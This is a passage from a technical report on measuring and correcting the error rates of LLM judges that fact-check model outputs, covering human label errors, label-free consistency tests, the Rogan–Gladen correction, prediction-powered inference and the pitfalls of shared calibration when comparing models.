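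The study tested choices between two answers, not fact-checking, so its rankings and thresholds don't apply to a judge that decides whether a claim is true. It is still necessary to correct for chance and to distinguish repeatability from accuracy, since a judge can give the same wrong verdict on every run.

When a judge checks a single claim, there is no second answer to swap it with, but an evaluator can shuffle the source passages or the list of possible labels and count how many verdicts change. The length result is the hardest to transfer because a longer answer usually contains more claims, which gives a fact-checking judge more chances to raise false alarms even if it has no preference about length.

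### Mistakes in the human labels

People miss errors, especially in long texts, so the human labels treated as the truth so far can be wrong. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined human labels of whole summaries. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but they suspected that annotators accept summaries that are mostly right.

Five open models judged each sentence in four existing benchmarks, and their verdicts were combined in two ways. The strict rule scores a text 0 if any sentence is unsupported, while the average is the fraction of sentences that are supported. A four-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence therefore scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.75 under the average. On two benchmarks, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, human labels correlated better with the average than with the strict score for all five judges.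 On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

The correlations alone are weak evidence, because a single false alarm changes the strict score completely but the average only slightly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the test works if the judges' error rates are low enough, and checked those rates by hand. But the proof assumes that errors are independent across sentences. In a hand-labelled sample from AggreFact-Other, only about 4% of summaries mixed supported and unsupported sentences. With so few mixed summaries, the two rules would nearly always agree if the judges made no mistakes, so much of the gap on that benchmark may come from the judges' errors.

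Their manual review is more convincing. They looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged the same sentence or sentences. Such summaries made up 2% to 40% of those labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. The reviewer labelled only the flagged sentences, without seeing the judges' verdicts or the original labels, and found 61 of the 78 unsupported.

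The same problem occurs within sentences. People labelled one sentence faithful even though it said a resolution passed with unanimous support and the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". With labels like this, a lenient judge could match the human labels better than a careful one. The safest remedy is to have people label individual claims, then compute the overall label from those using the strict rule.

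Experts can miss errors as well. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers labelled chatbot answers to medical questions. Pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time, but their agreement was only about 0.15 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. GPT-5 flagged another 389 sections where the annotators had reported no error.

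Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed, and found errors in 703. GPT-5 had missed 173 of these, so its verdicts couldn't replace the human labels either. The experts saw comments describing the suspected errors before they decided, which may have raised their count. A separate group of fact-checkers agreed with the experts on only about 73% of the sections.

Marking exactly where an error is can be difficult for people too. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), reviewers judged 45.3% of a sample of human annotations fully correct, compared with 49.5% of the models' annotations. These figures don't measure factual mistakes alone, because the tasks covered propaganda techniques as well as errors in generated text, and some annotations failed only because they had the wrong category.

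### Testing a judge without labels

Given such problems, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing judges without human labels. Its method, SAGE, gives a judge six answers to each of 650 questions and asks it to compare every pair in both orders. SAGE measures how often swapping the order changes the verdict, and how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong.

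The whole test takes 19,500 judgments, which Feng and colleagues estimate would cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model. Across 13 judges, the inconsistency scores had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates on two human-labelled benchmarks. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of varied ability, and on 25% when a single model wrote all the answers.

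SAGE can therefore help an evaluator reject bad judges cheaply, but it can't establish that a judge is accurate, because it gives only the minimum number of errors the judge makes. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would produce a perfectly consistent ranking.

Feng and colleagues also tested people, who were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. Different people saw the two orders of each pair, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people and aren't directly comparable with the judges' figures.

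For fact-checking, a similar test would pair claims that can't both be true. A judge that accepts both "The tower was completed in 1889" and "The tower was completed in 1899" has made a mistake, and the evaluator can count it without knowing the date.

### When the judge is right and the annotator is wrong

If the evidence shows that a judge has caught an error the annotator missed, the evaluator should correct the label. Otherwise, the judge's correct verdict counts as a false alarm. But reviewing only the disagreements can make the judge look better than it is.

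Suppose a judge catches 64 of 80 false claims and misses 16, and the annotator also missed eight of those 16. A review of every disagreement will recover all the false claims except these eight, because the judge and annotator agreed on them. The corrected labels will mark only 72 claims as false, so the judge's sensitivity will appear to be 64/72, or 89%, when it is really 64/80, or 80%.

In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in computer code, annotators first labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined every disagreement with the judge. The final agreement was 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. Because these figures were calculated after the review, they aren't comparable with figures from blind labels alone.

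A fairer review hides the earlier verdicts and includes some undisputed items. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing an inexpensive judge against GPT-6. People reassessed every label that either judge disputed in a 990-item subset, along with a control sample of undisputed items. An evaluator can use any errors found in the control sample to estimate how many remain in the other undisputed items. The sample may need to be large, because in the example above only eight of about 870 undisputed true labels are wrong.

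The reviewer should decide from the evidence, not from the judge's explanation. The evaluator should report agreement both before and after the corrections. If the dispute comes from an unclear rule, the annotators need to clarify the rule and relabel every item it affects, including those where they agreed with the judge. If the evidence can't settle a dispute, the evaluator can calculate sensitivity and specificity twice, once counting the claim as false and once as true, and use both results when correcting the reported error rate.

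## Correcting a reported error rate for the judge's mistakes

An evaluator who has measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity against human labels can use them in simple algebra to estimate how many claims are really false. This correction adds a lot of uncertainty, and it can rank two models in the wrong order if the judge is more accurate on one than on the other.

### From the flagged rate to the error rate

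A judge flags the false claims it catches and the true claims it mistakes for errors, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives J × true rate + (1 − specificity), where J is Youden's J. Therefore

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for judge models. That paper treats "correct" as the positive class, so its sensitivity and specificity are swapped relative to the ones used here.

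Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.94 flags 240 of model A's 2,000 claims, or 12%. J is 0.74, so the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.94 − 1) / 0.74 = 8.1%, or about 162 false claims. The judge catches 130 of them and also flags 110 of the 1,838 true claims.

The two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 23% for this judge. The flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below 23% and too low when it is above. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, shows the same pattern. Its judge decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so its mistakes cancel out at about 20%. When the raw rate was around 20%, the correction changed it by less than one percentage point. Raw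 rates of 5% to 8% changed more; the formula would correct a raw 5% to about 2%.

### The margin of error

The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Lee and colleagues combine their uncertainties as follows, with "error" as the positive class:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/m_t + r² × se(1 − se)/m_f] / J²

Here f is the flagged rate, n is the number of claims the judge graded, r is the corrected rate, se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m_t and m_f are the numbers of true and false claims in the calibration set.

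With a calibration set of 300 true claims and 100 false ones, model A's corrected error rate has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 4.2% to 12.1%. The uncorrected interval, which treats the judge's verdicts as correct, is much narrower, at 10.6% to 13.4%, but excludes the corrected estimate of 8.1%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where the judge's mistakes cancel out. Corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

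Most of model A's margin of error comes from the specificity.

| Source of uncertainty | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Flagged rate (2,000 claims) | 24% |
| Specificity (300 true claims) | 71% |
| Sensitivity (100 false claims) | 5% |

About 92% of model A's claims are true, so a small change in the judge's false alarm rate affects many claims. If the specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.94, the corrected error rate would fall from 8.1% to 6.8%. If the sensitivity were 0.79 instead of 0.80, it would rise only to 8.2%. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of claims, the margin of error would shrink only from 3.9 points to 3.4.

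Mistakes in the human labels also affect the corrected rate. The judge flagged 18 of the 300 claims that people had labelled true. If three of those 18 are really false, the corrected rate is 9.2%.

The formula also assumes that claims are independent, but errors often cluster within an answer. An evaluator can allow for this with a bootstrap that recalculates the result on many random resamples, each drawn from whole answers rather than single claims.

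Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether the error rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into a flagged rate instead of correcting the result. For a limit of 10%, the judge in the example should flag no more than 0.06 + 0.74 × 0.10 = 13.4% of claims. Model A's flagged rate of 12% is below that, though it would have failed a direct comparison with 10%. But the evaluator still has to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and the corrected interval includes 10%, so the evaluator can't conclude from these data that model A passes.

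### How to divide the labels

Since specificity matters most here, most of the labels should go to true claims. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for judges that are fairly accurate. In this report's terms, it is

m_f / m_t ≈ f/(1 − f) × √[(1 − se)/(1 − sp)]

For model A the ratio is about 0.25, so 400 labels should cover about 80 false claims and 320 true ones. This split gives a margin of error of 3.9 points, the same to one decimal place as labeling 100 false and 300 true claims. An even split would give 4.6 points. The evaluator doesn't know the judge's error rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten claims of each kind as a pilot and then dividing the rest of the budget by the rule.

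Evaluators can't easily choose how many false claims to label, because nobody knows which claims are false until people have checked them. They therefore often use a labeled set from another source where errors are more common. The correction still works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on that set as on the claims being evaluated.

An evaluator who can collect 400 human labels may get a more precise estimate by using them to measure the error rate directly, without the judge. If people checked 400 random claims from model A and found about 8% of them false, the margin of error would be 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using, assuming that it can grade unlimited claims. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction cannot beat human labels alone at any error rate unless both are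 above 85%. At an error rate of 8%, both must reach about 94%.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Chatbot Arena records which of two answers people prefer, and these preferences are harder to predict than whether a claim matches a source. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough.

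### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. But if the labelled claims are a random sample of the model's output, the labels are also direct evidence of the model's error rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels in both ways.

Suppose people label another 400 random claims from model A and find 36 false (9%), while the judge flags 52 of the same claims (13%). The judge overcounted by 4 percentage points on this sample. PPI subtracts those 4 points from the 12% that the judge flagged among the 2,000 unlabelled claims, which gives 8%.

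A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled claims − flagged rate on labelled claims)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. For this judge λ is about 0.44, so the estimate is 9% + 0.44 × (12% − 13%) = 8.6%. For a useless judge, λ would be about 0 and the estimate would be about the human rate.

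Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the tuned version is at least as precise as plain PPI, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. Their formulas give these margins for model A, with 400 random labels and 2,000 unlabelled claims:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.9 points |
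| Plain PPI | ±3.0 points |
| Human labels alone | ±2.7 points |
| Tuned PPI | ±2.2 points |

Only the tuned version improves on the human labels. Its gain is equivalent to having about 590 labels instead of 400.

The methods differ more when the judge is worse. Chen and colleagues tested them on about 1,400 Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the human labels for calibration. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI. But the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges apparently added no precision.

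PPI's main drawback is that it needs labels from a random sample of the output under test. In the earlier calibration set of 100 false and 300 true claims, the judge flagged 80 + 18 = 98 claims, two fewer than people did. Plain PPI would correct for this half-point undercount by raising model A's rate to 12.5%. Rogan–Gladen gives 8.1% with the same set because it uses the judge's accuracy on true and false claims separately.

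### Comparing two models

Suppose the same judge flags 9% of model B's 2,000 claims. With the error rates measured earlier, B's corrected rate is (0.09 + 0.94 − 1) / 0.74 = 4.1%, about half of model A's. The evaluator uses the same calibration set for both models.

The result looks convincing. Both calculations use the same specificity, so the specificity term cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, and the difference is the gap in flagged rates divided by J. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1.4 to 6.7 points, which is narrower than the interval for model A alone.

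A judge can be more accurate on one model's claims than on another's, for example because it shares one model's mistakes. If the specificity on B's claims is actually 0.98, B's corrected rate is (0.09 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.78 = 9.0%, which is slightly worse than A's. A difference of four percentage points in specificity reverses the ranking, and the interval doesn't account for it because its formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' claims.

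Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this mistake. With "error" as the positive class, it is

bias = [r × Δse − (1 − r) × Δsp] / J

where r is the model's true error rate, Δse and Δsp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on this model minus the borrowed values, and J is also the borrowed value. For model B the bias is −0.91 × 0.04 / 0.74, or −4.9 points. A lower J would make it larger.

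The alternative is model-specific calibration, which uses a separate set of labels for each model and so needs twice as many labels. If each set had 100 false and 300 true claims, B's estimated error rate would be 0.9 points higher than A's, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The evaluator would have to report that the data don't show which model is better.

Fiedler ran simulations in which one model was 5 points more accurate than the other. When the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared calibration was further from the truth than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Tuned PPI stayed fairly reliable because it used labels from each model. Sharing labels would remove that advantage. Fiedler shows that if PPI estimates one model's error rate from another's labels, the only λ that avoids bias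 is 1/J, which makes the method the same as Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler also tested the methods on real answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right option. The true labels came from the answer key. Shared calibration used only labels from Qwen's answers. On the biology questions, Gemma's true error rate was 4.8 percentage points lower than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated difference, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points.

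| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | +12.7 | +11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | +33.0 | +21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, model-specific | +0.2 | +6.6 |
| Tuned PPI, model-specific | −14.9 | −13.7 |

The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction moved the estimated difference between the models further from the truth. The error grew from 17.5 to 37.8 points with Mistral Large as the judge, and from 16.3 to 26.6 points with Gemma 4 31B. With Mistral Large, the shared correction's 95% interval was +19.4 to +49.3, so the entire interval favoured the wrong model. Mistral rejected 25% of Gemma's right answers but only 1% of Qwen's, and the shared correction applied Qwen's figure to both.

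Model-specific Rogan–Gladen used twice as many labels and gave intervals about 100 points wide. Tuned PPI needed no more labels than the shared correction and gave the difference the right sign, but greatly overestimated its size. Mistral's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so it contributed little to the estimate. The labelled questions probably happened to favour Gemma.

An evaluator can look for problems with a shared calibration by measuring J separately for each model. A clear difference in J is a good reason not to share calibration, but the lack of one doesn't show that sharing is safe. In biology the two values clearly differed. On the maths questions the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma's error rate 5.7 to 8.9 points above Qwen's when the two rates were almost equal.

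These judges had no reference answers and were weaker than the one in the example, with a J of at most 0.67 on those two subjects. A judge with reference answers would probably make fewer mistakes on both models, so its error rates would have less room to differ between them.

### When the judge's error rates are known only within bounds

Sometimes an evaluator knows only roughly how accurate a judge is. If the judge's sensitivity is between 0.75 and 0.85 and its specificity is between 0.92 and 0.96, model A's flagged rate of 12% is consistent with a true rate from 5.2% to 11.3%. Calculating these two extremes is quick and worth doing for any corrected rate.

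*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses such bounds to get a single estimate of the error rate. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the error rate r, sensitivity s and false alarm rate a (1 − specificity) that make the observed data most probable, with s and a restricted to values within the bounds. A labelled claim can be false and flagged (probability rs), false and missed (r(1 − s)), true and flagged ((1 − r)a), or true and passed ((1 − r)(1 − a)). An unlabelled claim is flagged with probability rs + (1 − r)a.

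The bounds are 75% intervals around the judge's sensitivity and specificity, as measured against the human labels. For the judge in the example, they would be roughly 0.75 to 0.84 for sensitivity and 0.92 to 0.95 for specificity. They narrow as the number of labels grows. They are meant to stop a small sample from producing implausible error rates for the judge.

The corrected estimate is somewhat biased if the true values lie outside the bounds. In the paper's analysis, which covers fixed values instead of intervals, more data doesn't reduce this bias. When errors are rare, most of the bias comes from a wrong false alarm rate. At an error rate of 8.1%, a mistake in the false alarm rate biases the estimate about 11 times as much as an equal mistake in sensitivity.

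In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI and similar methods, roughly the same improvement as labelling 10% more items. A version that first groups items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to 30%. Both gains were largest when labels were scarce. The tests didn't involve factual errors. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same model, so it doesn't solve the problem of shared calibration.

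### When not to correct

A reported error rate should be corrected even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between equally good systems. With a kappa of 0.81 between judge and humans, tests on the raw verdicts could find a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

But some judges are too poor to be worth correcting. Arawjo's criterion is ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. It determines how many labels tuned PPI is worth:

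effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

where m is the number of labelled items and N is the total. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and below 0.2 advises dropping the judge and using the human labels alone. For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.39 on model A. On a model with only 2% false claims, the same judge would have a ρ² of about 0.16. A judge can therefore stop being useful because the models it grades have improved.

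Arawjo also suggests at least 30 human labels per system. Thirty is far too few when errors are rare, since 30 random claims from model A would include only two or three false ones.

The Rogan–Gladen formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge in the example flagged 5% of a model's claims, the corrected rate would be −1.4%, because a judge with a specificity of 0.94 would be expected to flag about 6% of claims even if all of them were true. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had this problem in an audit of models that recommend products and films. The judge decided whether each recommended title existed in the catalogue. On the film catalogue, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero, so Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

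Ravikumar attributes this to having human labels for only three films that weren't in the catalogue. The false alarm rate seems to be the more direct cause. The published figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged one of 40 real titles, or 2.5%, and three of the four models had raw rates below that. One mistake in 40 is compatible with a false alarm rate from about 0.1% to 13%, so no formula could have produced a useful estimate from those labels. When a corrected rate is negative, reporting the raw rate with an explanation or labelling more claims is better than rounding up to zero.

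A reported error rate can't be corrected if the judge flags nothing, as happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions. The study's judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. At that sensitivity, a flagged rate of 10% could mean that about half the items are defective. The paper presents this only as a rough illustration, because it measured sensitivity per kind of defect and the flagged rate per turn of conversation. The same mismatch would arise if an evaluator tested a judge on single claims and used the result to correct an error rate for whole answers.

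### What to disclose

A report should include enough detail for a reader to redo the calculation. For model A, it should state that the judge flagged 240 of 2,000 claims, that the judge caught 80 of 100 false claims and wrongly flagged 18 of 300 true ones in the calibration set, and that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 8.1% with a 95% interval of 4.2% to 12.1%. It should show the raw and corrected rates side by side and state which sources of uncertainty the interval covers, because an interval calculated as if the judge's error rates were known exactly will be too narrow.

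The evaluator should report where the labelled claims came from, whether they were a random sample, and which models wrote them. Arawjo adds to this list the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and how the human raters worked. Nobody should tune the judge's prompt on the labelled claims, even informally, because that makes the correction too small.

For a comparison of models, Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, the difference in J with its interval, and whether the models shared a calibration set. If J is low or differs clearly between the models, the evaluator should weaken the conclusion instead of looking for a method that gives a better-looking result. For example, if there are no labels from model B, the evaluator could report that the judge flagged fewer of B's claims than model A's, but not that B makes fewer errors.
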